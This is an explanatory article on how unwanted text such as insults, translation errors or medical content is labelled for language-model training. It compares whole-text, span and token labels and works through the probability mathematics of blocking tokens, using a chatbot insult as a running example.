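# Labelling unwanted text for training: whole texts, spans and single tokens

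## What are token-level, span-level and sequence-level labels?

A language model is a program that produces text one small piece, or token, at a time. It learns to do this from example texts, and it sometimes produces things its developers do not want, such as insults, false statements or stock phrases. Training can make such text rarer, but only if a person or another program has labelled what is unwanted in a set of examples. A sequence-level label applies to a whole text, and a span-level label applies to a run of neighbouring words within it. With token-level labels, every token gets its own label.

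### Tokens, prefixes and the training loss

A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer words are split into several. *Learning from others' mistakes* (Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues, 2024), a paper on machine translation, gives the example of "disguise", which is split into "dis" and "guise".

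A language model computes a probability for each token that might come next, given the prefix, which is all the text up to that point. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) sketches a model with the prefix "So long and thanks for". It gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the prefix and computes again. If it has drawn "all", then "the" comes next with probability 0.77. An odd word early on therefore changes the probabilities for every later one.

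The probability of a longer piece of text is the product of the next-token probabilities along the way. In the textbook's example the chance of getting "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text deGeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, state the general rule, which for a text of T tokens comes to

p(text) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁ … x_T₋₁)

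where x₁ is the first token, x₂ the next, and the bar means "given". The rule also works for a span inside a text: multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

Ordinary training uses the same quantities. At each position of an example text, the training program looks up the probability p that the model gave to the token actually standing there, and charges a cost of −log p. A token with probability 1 costs nothing, one with probability 0.44 costs 0.82, and one with probability 0.01 costs 4.6 (in natural logarithms). The sum of these costs is the cross-entropy loss:

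loss = − Σ log p(x_t | all tokens before x_t)

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower this sum. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, lowering the loss makes the whole text more probable.

Each token has its own term in the sum, so training can drop or negate one token's term without changing its neighbours' terms. Each token is also part of the prefix for every later token, so the model still receives a token as context when training no longer rewards the model for producing it.

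### One sentence, labelled three ways

Suppose a shop's chatbot has written "This phone is a piece of crap", and the shop wants it to stop writing such things. For simplicity, assume each of the seven words is one token. One reviewer marks the whole sentence as bad, another marks "piece of crap", and a third marks only "crap" because they consider "piece" and "of" harmless.

Fine labels are easy to turn into coarse ones. Professional translators who grade machine translations highlight each error and rate how serious it is. In the grading scheme behind the translation study by Zhang and colleagues, a major error counts 5 points, most minor errors count 1 and a minor punctuation slip counts 0.1. The total is the score for the whole translation. The errors can't be recovered from that total, since 5 points may mean one major error or five minor ones. Adding is also only one way to combine token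 scores into a score for the text. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2023) suggests that the highest token score may sometimes reflect a text's quality better than the sum does. For an insult, it is probably more natural to judge the text by its worst token, because "crap" spoils the sentence however polite the other six words are.

Token-level labels can also come from judgements of longer stretches of text. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier to label every token 0 or 1. In the paper's experiments on toxic language, the classifier scores whole sentences, and each token takes its value from the score of its sentence. "This" and "phone" would therefore get the same label as "crap".

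Converting a highlighted span into marked tokens involves a smaller kind of rounding. The translation study by Zhang and colleagues marks any token with at least one character inside the span. If a reviewer highlights the first four letters of "crappy" and the model's vocabulary has the word as a single token, the whole word is marked.

### Part of a bad phrase, or already bad?

Even when each token has a verdict of its own, the verdict can mean two quite different things.

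A span-membership label marks a token as part of an unwanted span, judged from the whole text. In the running example, "piece", "of" and "crap" get this label. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) uses labels of this kind to try to keep medical knowledge out of a model. It aims to label the whole phrase "insert the catheter" as medical, although "insert" and "the" are ordinary words elsewhere. Its classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security depending on the context. The label therefore applies to one occurrence of a token in one text, and a list of forbidden words could not replace it. The label also depends on later words. In the running example, "piece" is labelled as unwanted because "crap" comes two words later.

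A prefix-based label marks a token if the text up to and including it is already unacceptable, however the text continues. To assign these labels, a reviewer would read the sentence from left to right with the later tokens covered. In "This phone is a piece of crap", the first token the reviewer would mark is "crap", because "This phone is a piece of" is harmless and could still end in "engineering".

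Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024), in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, argue that labels should ideally follow the prefix-based rule, because it fits the way a model writes. Marking a token then means that the model should give it zero probability after that particular prefix. They conclude that a reviewer should not necessarily mark every token of an unwanted phrase, since its opening words may also begin an acceptable one. For their own data, though, they simplify and treat an unwanted phrase as unwanted from its first token. They consider this reasonable as long as good replacements for the phrase do not begin with the same words. Whether "piece of crap" meets that condition depends on what the shop would like to read instead. "This phone is a disappointment" differs from the insult before "piece", so marking "piece" does not affect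 it. "This phone is a piece of engineering" shares "piece of" with the insult, so marking those words would rule out this replacement too.

The Qwen3Guard technical report (Qwen, 2025) uses a version of the prefix-based label. Qwen3Guard is a set of programs that check conversations with a language model for unsafe content. One of them checks an answer token by token as it appears, so its training data has to show where an answer turns bad. Labelling starts with an answer that has a single verdict, such as "unsafe". For each prefix of that answer, several language models write continuations, and a classifier judges each completed text. If it judges at least 85 per cent of them unsafe or controversial, the prefix is suspect. A large language model then judges the prefix alone, with instructions not to guess what follows. The first token at which both checks give a bad result is the boundary,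 and that token and every later one receive the answer's original verdict.

The extra check, judging the prefix on its own, is needed because models sometimes continue harmless text with bad text. The continuations measure how likely the text is to become unacceptable, not whether it already is. In the running example, a rude enough model might finish "This phone is a piece of" with an insult nine times out of ten, even though those six words are not an insult.

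Suppose now that the chatbot had gone on writing: "This phone is a piece of crap and I want a refund". Applied to this longer sentence, the definitions disagree at both ends of the insult:

| Kind of label | "This phone is a" | "piece of" | "crap" | "and I want a refund" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-level, copied to each token | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Span-membership | fine | bad | bad | fine |
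| Prefix-based | fine | fine | bad | bad |

The request for a refund is polite, so a reviewer looking for bad phrases would not mark it. It is still bad under the prefix-based rule, because no continuation can remove the earlier insult.

Some token labels follow neither definition. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a shortcut that marks the content words in texts already known to be harmful and leaves out function words such as "a" and "of". In the chatbot's sentence, this would mark "phone" as well as "piece" and "crap". The term "token-level labels" therefore doesn't specify which tokens are labelled or why.

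### What training can do with a mark

Wang and colleagues use a formula that shows where a token label enters the training loss. Write p_t for the probability of the token at position t, and l_t for its label, which is 1 if the token is unwanted and 0 otherwise. Then

loss = − Σ [ (1 − l_t) × log p_t + l_t × f_t ]

Acceptable tokens keep their ordinary cross-entropy term. For unwanted tokens the developer chooses some other term, f_t.

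Training can leave out marked text by discarding it, replacing it with a meaningless placeholder, or masking its loss. Loss masking sets f_t to zero for a marked token, but the model still reads the token as context. Training can also penalise marked text, most often with the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), which Welleck and colleagues introduced. This loss is close to zero for an improbable token and grows without limit as p approaches 1. A third option is to make another text more probable relative to the marked one. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does this with preference pairs, each containing two answers to the same prompt, one labelled as better.

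Preference pairs usually record which of two whole answers is better. A reviewer might prefer "This phone is a disappointment" to "This phone is a piece of crap" without marking any particular word. But the model assigns probabilities to single tokens, and the ordinary training loss has a separate term for each one. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* calls this difference a "granularity mismatch".

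### Why the size of the mark matters

A text is usually unwanted because of only part of it. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi argue on this basis against filtering, which drops every training text that contains something bad, because it also drops the acceptable language nearby. Filtering out the chatbot's seven-word sentence would drop four acceptable words if the fault is in "piece of crap", or six if it is only in "crap".

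The loss of four words matters because some subjects and ways of speaking turn up near bad language more often than others, so more of that text is lost. People who are angry about a phone swear more than people who like theirs, so a shop that discards every review with a swear word in it also discards many of its complaints. Zhang and colleagues cite a more serious case from Welbl and colleagues in 2021, in which training on data filtered to be less toxic made a model worse at predicting text in general, and disproportionately worse at predicting text associated with minority groups.

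Unwanted text can also appear in very short pieces inside long documents. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, learned basic French from English training documents, some of which contained an occasional French phrase such as "Je ne suis pas un imbecile". Preventing this by discarding whole documents would mean losing a lot of harmless English to remove a few French sentences.

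When training penalises text instead of discarding it, a coarse label can make the model less likely to produce harmless words. Penalising every token of "This phone is a piece of crap" lowers the probability of "phone" after "This" and of "is" after "This phone", even though many sentences the shop wants begin with those words. If the sentence were discarded, the model would just learn nothing from it.

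A mark can also cover too few tokens. If a filter removed only "catheter", the model would still learn to write "insert the", which is why Rathi and Radford want to remove the whole phrase. If only "crap" is marked, ordinary training continues on the other six tokens, so the model still learns to write "This phone is a piece of". Whether that is a problem depends on how often those words lead to something acceptable.

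## Why can some tokens of an unwanted phrase be acceptable?

The shop wants to get rid of "piece of crap", but it doesn't object to "piece" or "of". If a chatbot can no longer write "piece" after "This phone is a", it can't call a phone a piece of art either. The prefix-based rule that Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi recommend (the prefix rule, for short) marks only "crap", because the text is still acceptable after "piece" and after "of".

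### Is a phrase bad from its first word?

For their own data they assume that a phrase is unwanted from its first token, provided that good replacements begin differently. In one case that meets this condition, their small summarising model (220 million parameters) wrote about flights "between the UK and the Republic of Ireland", and their labelling program marked "UK" because it did not find the name in the article. A retrained version wrote "between the two countries". The two versions first differ at the marked token, so marking it does not rule out the good one.

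The condition fails when two names share a first word. The same program marks every word of any name that it can't find in the article. If the article is about New Orleans and the summary contains "New York", the program marks both words, and training then pushes the probability of "New" towards zero where "New Orleans" should begin. The assumption suits a one-word insult but is risky for any phrase that opens with ordinary words, such as "piece of crap".

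One problem with the stricter rule is that it assumes later words can't repair earlier ones. In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, which is about blocking errors while a model writes, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) explicitly assume that once a text contains an error, every longer version of it does too. They warn that a developer has to define "error" carefully for this to hold. Some harmless words contain a profane one, so a filter that checks only letters reacts too early. In Python, the fragment "example(foo.bar" looks wrong if nothing has defined "foo", but the rest of the line can still define it. Ordinary prose has many similar cases. "This phone is a piece of crap" might continue "is what my brother said before he tried it", and someone at the shop has to decide whether the full sentence is acceptable.

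Even when a text is clearly bad, the exact token where it turned bad may be hard to find. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) test programs that interrupt unsafe answers. Their benchmark gives only the sentence in which each answer becomes unsafe. That sentence usually opens with neutral words, so they don't treat its start as the onset, and they count an interruption as timely if it comes by the sentence's end. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) argues that harm often comes from a combination of words, so it labels prefixes that grow by one sentence at a time instead of single tokens.

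*Run One, Get Two* (2026) keeps token labels and follows the prefix rule, using a second model to look for the onset. When that model finds no onset in an answer known to be unsafe, the method labels all the sampled positions safe and only the answer's final token unsafe. That seems a fair way to treat an answer that is bad as a whole but has no single offending word.

### Harmless beginnings and harmless endings

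The early tokens of an unwanted phrase are acceptable when they can also begin acceptable text. Kavumba and colleagues give the extreme case, in which copying an unsafe answer's label to all its prefixes would mark openings such as "I", "The" and "This" as unsafe. The same problem occurs within words. In *Antislop*, a study of the stock phrases that language models overuse, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) suppose that the word "catatonic" consists of the tokens "cat" and "atonic". A developer who bans the word by banning its first token also bans every other word that starts with that token.

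They measured how much such bans damage Gemma-3-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters. With 8,000 banned words and phrases, the quality of its stories, as judged by GPT-5, fell to 28 out of 100, and the text became repetitive, misspelt and incoherent. They call the method unusable at 2,000. A tool that waited until a whole phrase had appeared before acting handled 8,000 without any loss of quality, so the damage came from acting too early rather than from the length of the list. These bans apply wherever the token might come up. Marking a token in a training text is milder because the mark concerns only one prefix, although the model will apply what it learns there to similar prefixes.

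Late tokens in an unwanted phrase can be acceptable for a different reason, which is that the tokens before them leave few sensible continuations. In their translation study, Zhang and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which the correct translation is "Give me an example of a blessing in adversity" and a system writes "Give me a story about a blessing in disguise". A reviewer marks "disguise", which the tokenizer splits into "dis" and "guise". But after "a blessing in dis", the token "guise" is about the most sensible thing a model could write, and training the model to avoid it there would teach it to misspell words. The mistake was starting the word, so the token to mark is "dis". Even "dis" may be acceptable, since it could also begin "distress", which is close in meaning to "adversity".

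The reviewer in this example also marks "a story about". The word "a" could begin many good translations, and "about" follows naturally from "a story", so the problem is mostly "story". A rule that always picks the first token, or always the last, would miss it.

These choices depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens from the model's vocabulary. If "catatonic" were a single token, it would have no acceptable first part, and banning it would affect no other word. If the vocabulary had "crap" only as "cr" and "ap", there would be one more point where the insult could still become something else, such as "piece of craftsmanship", provided the tokenizer also cuts that word after "cr". A reviewer who highlights words on a screen doesn't see these cuts. The cuts also don't carry over from one model to another, which is one reason Kavumba and colleagues attach their labels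 to stretches of text rather than numbered token positions.

The mismatch is easy to see in formal languages. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small language with three operators called "bvand", "bvlshr" and "bvor". A model may write "b" and "v" as separate tokens, which leaves all three operators possible until the next token narrows them down. If a developer wanted to forbid just one operator, "bv" would be as acceptable as "piece of".

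### The insult with numbers

Suppose that after "This phone is a", the chatbot writes "piece" with probability 0.10. "Of" always follows "piece", and the next word is then "crap" with probability 0.6, "art" with 0.3 or "history" with 0.1. No other continuation contains the insult. These numbers are invented, and the results calculated from them below are not published findings.

The violation probability is the chance that the chatbot, continuing from a given prefix, will produce the insult. After "This phone is a", it is 0.10 × 0.6, or 0.06. It rises to 0.6 after "piece" and stays there after "piece of". Writing "crap" then raises it to 1, while writing "art" or "history" lowers it to 0. The prefix rule picks out only "crap", the token that raises the probability to 1. It treats "piece" like the harmless alternatives, although "piece" makes the insult ten times as likely.

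To say what the probabilities ought to become, one needs a target. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi choose the model that never produces the unwanted text and otherwise stays as close as possible to the old one. They measure closeness by the KL divergence, which for a new distribution q and an old one p is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(text) × log [ q(text) / p(text) ]

The sum runs over all texts, and the divergence is zero if q and p are the same. Their order matters because the aim is to give the insult zero probability. If they were swapped, the divergence would be infinite whenever the new model gave zero probability to a text the old one could write.

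The solution gives every unwanted text a probability of zero and divides the probability of every other text by the total that remains, which is 0.94 here. Letting the old chatbot write and throwing away each text that contains the insult would produce the same distribution, so the target is the old model conditioned on its text not containing the insult.

It takes one line to see why nothing can be closer. Call the target p_new. On every acceptable text, p is 0.94 × p_new. For any q that avoids the insult, therefore,

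KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p_new) + log(1/0.94)

The last term is 0.062 in natural logarithms, and no choice of q can reduce it. The other term is zero only if q equals p_new.

This target concerns whole texts, while the chatbot picks one token at a time. Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*, derive the translation. In terms of violation probabilities it reads

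p_new(token) = p(token) × (1 − violation probability after it) / (1 − violation probability before it)

This result comes from adding up the target probabilities of all texts that begin with a given prefix. The old model gives the prefix a probability p(prefix). Multiplying this by 1 minus the violation probability gives the part that leads to acceptable text, and dividing that part by 0.94 gives the prefix's probability under the target. The same calculation gives the target probability of the prefix plus one more token. Dividing this second probability by the first gives the token's new probability, and both p(prefix) and 0.94 cancel.

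For the insult the formula gives:

- "piece": 0.10 × 0.4 / 0.94 = 0.043
- another word in its place: 0.90 × 1 / 0.94 = 0.957
- "of": 1 × 0.4 / 0.4 = 1
- "crap": 0.6 × 0 / 0.4 = 0
- "art": 0.3 × 1 / 0.4 = 0.75
- "history": 0.1 × 1 / 0.4 = 0.25

The new probabilities add up to 1 at each position without further scaling. Meng and colleagues show that this is because the chance of a good ending before a token is the average of the chances after each possible token, weighted by how likely each token is. Here that average is 0.10 × 0.4 + 0.90 × 1 = 0.94. They also prove that no other set of next-token probabilities produces the same target.

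"Piece" loses more than half its probability, though a reviewer who follows the prefix rule would leave it unmarked. "Of" is also in the phrase but loses nothing, because it is certain once the chatbot has written "piece" and so adds no risk. How much probability a token loses depends on how far it raises the violation probability above its value one step earlier.

The formula also slightly changes the probabilities of the words before the phrase. Suppose "a" had probability 0.5 after "This phone is" and no other word there could lead to the insult. The violation probability is 0.03 before "a" and 0.06 after it, so the formula lowers the probability of "a" from 0.5 to 0.485. The correction is usually smaller for earlier words.

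After "crap", the formula is undefined: the violation probability is 1 both before and after any further token, which gives zero divided by zero. A model that never writes "crap" in this place never has to continue from it, so any probabilities would do for the next word. The same would be true of "guise" if no acceptable translation began with "a blessing in dis", because "guise" would come too late to cause the violation or to be part of an acceptable translation. Zhang and colleagues call such tokens off-trajectory in their translation study.

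### Blocking a single token

A yes-or-no mark on a token contains no violation probabilities, so it supports a cruder change. This change sets the marked token's probability to zero at that position and renormalises the other tokens' probabilities, scaling them up until they add up to 1 again. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi use the resulting distribution as the training target wherever a token is marked, and their experiments show how well a model learns it.

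Under the prefix rule the chatbot would lose "crap" after "piece of". Under the assumption that a phrase is bad from its first token, it would lose "piece" after "This phone is a", and no text could get as far as "crap". Both changes remove the insult completely, and they do very different things to everything else:

| What follows "This phone is a" | Old model | Exact correction | Only "crap" set to zero | "Piece" set to zero |
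|---|---|---|---|---|
| another word | 0.90 | 0.957 | 0.90 | 1 |
| "piece of art" | 0.03 | 0.032 | 0.075 | 0 |
| "piece of history" | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.025 | 0 |
| "piece of crap" | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KL divergence from the old model | 0 | 0.062 | 0.092 | 0.105 |

If only "crap" is removed, the chatbot still starts on "piece" as often as before. All the probability of the insult goes to the two acceptable phrases with the same beginning, and "piece of art" becomes two and a half times as common. If "piece" is removed, both of those phrases disappear too. The exact correction keeps all the acceptable phrases in their old proportions, and each becomes about 6 per cent more common.

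The divergences follow from the table. If only "crap" is removed, a tenth of the new model's output consists of texts that are 2.5 times as probable as before, so the divergence is 0.10 × log 2.5, or 0.092. If "piece" is removed, all of the new model's output is 1/0.9 times as probable as before, so the divergence is log(1/0.9), or 0.105. For this insult, marking the last token is slightly less disruptive.

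### When blocking the first token disturbs less

The margin depends on how often the first token leads to the insult. Let f be the probability of the first token and v the violation probability after it, and assume, as with "of", that the words in between are certain. Setting the first token to zero costs −log(1 − f). Setting the last one to zero costs −f × log(1 − v), because only the fraction f of texts changes and each of them becomes 1/(1 − v) times as probable. Blocking the first token is the smaller disturbance if

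−log(1 − f) < −f × log(1 − v)

Dividing by f and taking exponentials turns this into

v > 1 − (1 − f)^(1/f)

For a rare first token, (1 − f)^(1/f) is close to 1/e, or 0.37, so the break-even violation probability is about 63 per cent. It rises as the first token becomes more common, to 65 per cent at f = 0.10 and 75 per cent at f = 0.50. The chatbot's violation probability after "piece" is 60 per cent, just below the break-even.

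For a ruder chatbot, blocking "piece" would be better than blocking only "crap". If "piece of" led to "crap" nine times in ten, blocking only "crap" would change the chatbot's output distribution by 0.230. Blocking "piece" would change it by 0.105, only slightly more than the exact correction's 0.094. It would also remove "piece of art", but this chatbot would rarely say that anyway. So the assumption that a phrase is bad from the start can be a good approximation even where its stated condition fails, provided the opening words rarely begin anything else.

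The break-even point is specific to KL divergence, and another measure would shift or remove it. Total variation distance, for example, is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. By that measure, blocking only "crap" moves 0.06, the same as the exact correction, and blocking "piece" moves 0.10. The last-token rule never does worse than the first-token rule here, because it moves only the probability of the insult itself. It puts that probability in a different place than the exact correction does, but total variation from the old model doesn't measure where the probability goes.

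A developer may also value particular phrases more than either measure reflects. The KL divergence used here penalizes text that becomes more common. If an acceptable phrase disappears, the only penalty comes from the text that replaces it. A shop whose slogan is "a piece of art" would probably rather see the slogan too often than never, regardless of the violation probability.

### One position at a time or the whole text at once

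Marking only "crap" follows the prefix rule exactly, but the result is still not the closest model that avoids the insult. Renormalising happens separately at each position, so the probability taken from "crap" can only go to other words after "piece of". Conditioning on the whole text being acceptable spreads that probability over all acceptable texts, including those without "piece".

Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi don't discuss this difference. They define their target for whole texts, then zero and renormalise token by token, reasoning that a model which matches the target for every prefix also matches it overall. That would be true if the token targets came from the exact formula, but it generally isn't true of renormalised ones. For example, the whole-text target gives "piece" a probability of 0.043, while the token targets leave it at 0.10. The paper does mention Meng and colleagues'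 work as a way to get token targets from verdicts on whole texts, and those targets would be exact.

Research on constrained decoding has studied the same distortion in detail. Constrained decoding makes a model follow certain rules as it writes, such as the grammar of a programming language, by blocking each token that would break them. It does this without changing the trained model. In an example from Melcer and colleagues, a model writes two letters, each A or B with equal probability, and AA is forbidden. The other three texts should each have a probability of one third, but blocking the second A gives AB a probability of one half. This would be true even if the model had originally written B after A only once in ten thousand times, because it would still start with A half the time and B would then be the only letter allowed.

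In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked Mixtral-8x7B, an open model released in 2023, for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, and it complied about 90 per cent of the time. When they imposed a grammar that allows only 00000 or any five-digit binary string starting with 1, just 30 per cent of the strings ended in 1. Both digits were allowed in first place and were about equally likely, so the model often began with 0, after which the grammar allowed only 00000. They call the chance that a prefix will end in a valid text its "expected future grammaticality", which is 1 minus the violation probability. Ordinary constrained decoding treats this chance as 1 for any token that has at least one valid ending. *GrammarRL* (2026) makes the same point about current methods, which allow a token if any valid completion exists, however improbable.

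The size of the error depends on the rules. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that blocking and renormalising at a position is exact if and only if every allowed token there has the same chance of a valid ending. This holds after "piece of", since "art" and "history" are equally safe. It fails one step earlier, where "piece" has a 0.4 chance of a valid ending and the other words have a chance of 1. Their formula for the resulting divergence from the exact correction gives 0.023 for the choice between "piece" and the other words.

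In their measurements on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, the total variation distance between the blocked model and the exact target lay between 0.17 and 0.68 for small sets of valid texts in the data format JSON. For strings of correctly nested brackets it was 0.996, which means that the two distributions barely overlapped. The bracket task is extreme because the unconstrained model produced a valid string only about once in ten million attempts. A shop that bans a single insult excludes far less text. In simulations by Melcer and colleagues, a narrow ban also caused much less distortion than a broad one. With three equally likely letters and texts three letters long, a ban on AAA alone led to a divergence of 0.0075 from the ideal, and a ban on everything that starts with A except AAC raised it to 0.38.

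Blocking each forbidden token as it comes up can still visibly damage real text. Melcer and colleagues did this with Mistral-7B, a model from 2023, to make it answer prompts without using a given vowel. Its instructions for tying a tie without the letter i included the words "necktube" and "unches". Presumably the model had started on "necktie" and "inches" and had to finish the words another way. In other answers it swapped Latin letters for Cyrillic ones that look the same. Human raters gave the blocked texts 3.56 out of 5 for quality and the unrestricted ones 4.68. A method that could go back and choose earlier tokens again scored 4.52, so most of the loss came from being unable to change earlier tokens rather than from avoiding the vowel.

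They found the same pattern in code. StarCoder2, a 15-billion-parameter model, sometimes writes calls to functions that don't exist. On the tasks where blocking such calls changed at least one answer, replacing just the offending token raised the share of programs that passed their tests only from 21.4 to 22.1 per cent. Methods that could also revise earlier tokens reached about 26 per cent. The wrong decision may come several tokens before the invented name.

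The exact correction would prevent all this, but it can rarely be computed. It requires the violation probability after every candidate token, which is a sum over every possible continuation of the text. Nie and colleagues prove that for general grammars this calculation belongs to a class of counting problems with no known efficient method, even if the language model's token probabilities don't depend on context. Park and colleagues devised a procedure that approaches the exact probabilities by recording each dead end it reaches, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that it can take thousands of samples to begin converging. Meng and colleagues, and later Özgü and colleagues, train a small additional model to estimate the chance of a valid ending.

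If errors are rare, it takes less computation to get texts from the exact distribution by letting the model write, discarding any text with an error and trying again. The shop's chatbot would need 1/0.94 attempts per sentence on average, or about 106 for every 100 sentences it keeps. If an error can occur at any token, long texts take many more attempts. Melcer and colleagues put the average number at 1/(1 − p)^d for a text of d tokens with an error chance of p at each. At 1 per cent per token, a text of 200 tokens takes about seven and a half attempts, and one of 1,000 tokens takes more than 23,000.

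## Who marks the tokens, and how accurate are the marks?

The results of training on yes-or-no marks depend on where people or programs start and end each mark, and on how often they miss unwanted text or mark harmless text.

### Marks made by people

The SemEval-2021 toxic spans task was a research competition in which programs had to find the toxic parts of online comments, drawn from a larger collection called Civil Comments. According to Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi, annotators labelled spans that were "insulting, threatening, an identity-based attack, profane/obscene, or otherwise toxic". The labels apply to characters, so a span can start or stop inside a word.

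Under this definition, annotators mark which words are toxic, rather than the word at which a comment turns toxic, so their marks give span-membership labels. Annotators can follow the instructions correctly and still disagree about where a span starts or ends. For example, one may highlight "piece of crap" and another only "crap".

Researchers usually score such marks with a measure called F1. Precision (P) is the share of marked text that the reference also marks. Recall (R) is the share of the reference's marked text that the marker found. F1 combines them:

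F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Character-level F1 can be low even when two annotators find the same insult. Suppose the reference marks all 13 characters of "piece of crap", including spaces, and a second annotator marks only the 4 in "crap". Precision is 1, recall is 4/13 and F1 is 0.47. An F1 of 0.6 over a whole dataset may therefore come from a marker who found nearly all the insults but chose different boundaries, or from one who missed many of them altogether. It doesn't mean that the marker missed 40 per cent of the insults.

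The scheme for grading machine translations, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), is more elaborate. Each year the organisers of a translation competition have people score the submitted systems, and professional translators mark up the output of the best ones. Each error they highlight gets a category, such as accuracy or fluency, and a severity. Besides the weights for minor and major errors, the scheme has a weight of 25 for a "non-translation", equal to five major errors. Zhang and colleagues reduce this weight to 5 when they train on the data.

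Marking the tokens took a lot of work. Their training set has about 2,900 English texts with 28,000 German translations, and about 3,100 Chinese texts with 31,000 English translations, or roughly ten translations of each text. The translators marked an average of 11.0 per cent of the tokens in a German translation and 13.6 per cent in an English one. The standard deviations, 19.6 and 19.2 points, are larger than the averages, which suggests that many translations have few marks or none while some are mostly error. Translations average about 40 tokens, so the translators marked only four or five tokens in each on average.

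Marking spans may take no longer than judging whole texts, because an annotator has to find an insult before calling a text insulting. In one experiment on long answers to questions, the two tasks took similar amounts of time. But someone still has to read every text, and a model can write new ones much faster than people can read them.

### Programs trained on human marks

Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi needed marks on text that their own model had written, so they trained a program to imitate the annotators of the toxic comments. They retrained a small neural network from the text-processing library spaCy to find toxic spans instead of names of people and places. Its F1 was 65.8 per cent on test comments and 59.5 per cent on a validation set.

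The tagger scored 65.1 on the comments it had learned from, no better than on the test comments, so overfitting doesn't explain its errors. Either the network was too simple to learn the annotators' rule, or the annotators didn't follow one consistent rule. In both cases, differences over where spans start and end could account for some of the errors.

The same tagger was used to measure the result. It found toxic spans in 8.2 per cent of the original model's replies, and success meant lowering that figure. If the tagger never recognises a certain kind of insult, training doesn't discourage it and the evaluation doesn't count it. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi call their definition of toxicity simplistic, and say the experiments were meant to compare training methods. They also warn that unflagged bad words can become more common after training, because the probability taken from flagged words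 is redistributed to other words.

Large language models can mark text without special training, but an early attempt was inaccurate. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, then a leading Google model, to find errors in translations. Putting human-marked translations of the same source text into the prompt as examples worked better than fine-tuning on several years of MQM data. The researchers then had people mark the same translations as Gemini and compared the two sets of marks character by character. Only 14.3 per cent of the characters Gemini marked belonged to an error that a person had marked (its precision), and it marked only 28.8 per cent of the characters that people had marked (its recall). Its F1 was 19.1 per cent.

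By a rough calculation, Gemini's F1 was no better than that of a program that marked every character as wrong. Such a program would have a recall of 100 per cent and a precision equal to the share of text that is wrong. If that share were between 11.0 and 13.6 per cent, as in the training translations, its F1 would be between 20 and 24. The comparison isn't exact, because the translations Gemini was tested on came from a weaker system and probably contained more errors, which would raise the program's score.

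Zhang and colleagues take the result as a reason to train on human marks directly. Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the figure is a poor guide to what a current one could do. It also doesn't apply to every kind of mark, since a mistranslation is harder to locate than a swear word. Still, the larger projects of 2025 and 2026 described below ask a language model about larger units, such as sentences or whole answers, and derive the token labels in some other way, instead of just asking it which tokens are bad.

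### Labelling medical tokens from a model's activations

Rathi and Radford had to label an entire collection of training text to keep medical knowledge out of a model. Their definition of medical content includes symptoms, treatments, drugs, virology and neurology, but excludes psychiatry, public health, epidemiology, pregnancy and childcare. They based it mostly on the topics in the medical exams they later used to test their models. Whether a token label is right or wrong depends on this definition.

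Rathi and Radford used a language model's activations, rather than people, to mark tokens. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally for each token, and they are hard to interpret individually. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite these numbers as a combination of a few features from a large set. Many of these features respond to a recognisable topic. Rathi and Radford used an existing autoencoder, with about 16,000 features, for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters.

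The language model Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of each feature, and a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the description was medical. An automatic score measured how well each description fitted its feature, and descriptions scoring below 0.9 were discarded. This left 600 medical features, some covering general references to health and others as specific as research data on a single drug.

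A token then counts as medical if at least two of the 600 features are unusually active on it, meaning four standard deviations above the feature's average. The rule requires two features because one alone is unreliable. Some features are poorly described, and a feature for health in general may also respond to ordinary biochemistry.

These strict conditions find words like "catheter", but they would often miss the words around it. A second, looser rule therefore also labels a token as medical if it is next to a medical token and any of the 600 features is active on it at all. The program repeats this step until no more tokens qualify, so the label can spread from "catheter" to "the" and then to "insert".

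Spreading also helps because Gemma 2 processes text from left to right. Its activations at "insert" cannot depend on "catheter", which comes later, so the strict rule is unlikely to mark "insert" unless the earlier text was already strongly medical. With spreading, the label can depend on the next words, though there must still be a weak medical signal at "insert" itself.

The same procedure could label insults. In the chatbot's sentence, features for rude language would probably respond strongly to "crap". The label would spread to "of" and "piece" only if the features responded at least weakly to those words, and it might wrongly include "a" too. Rathi and Radford chose their thresholds mostly by looking at the results, and they describe the labels as noisy in systematic ways.

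Running a 9-billion-parameter model over all the training text would take too much compute, so the researchers used the autoencoder on a sample and trained a less compute-intensive classifier to imitate it. The sample has 128,000 documents, about three quarters of them academic texts and the rest web pages. From these they drew 8.2 million tokens, half medical and half not.

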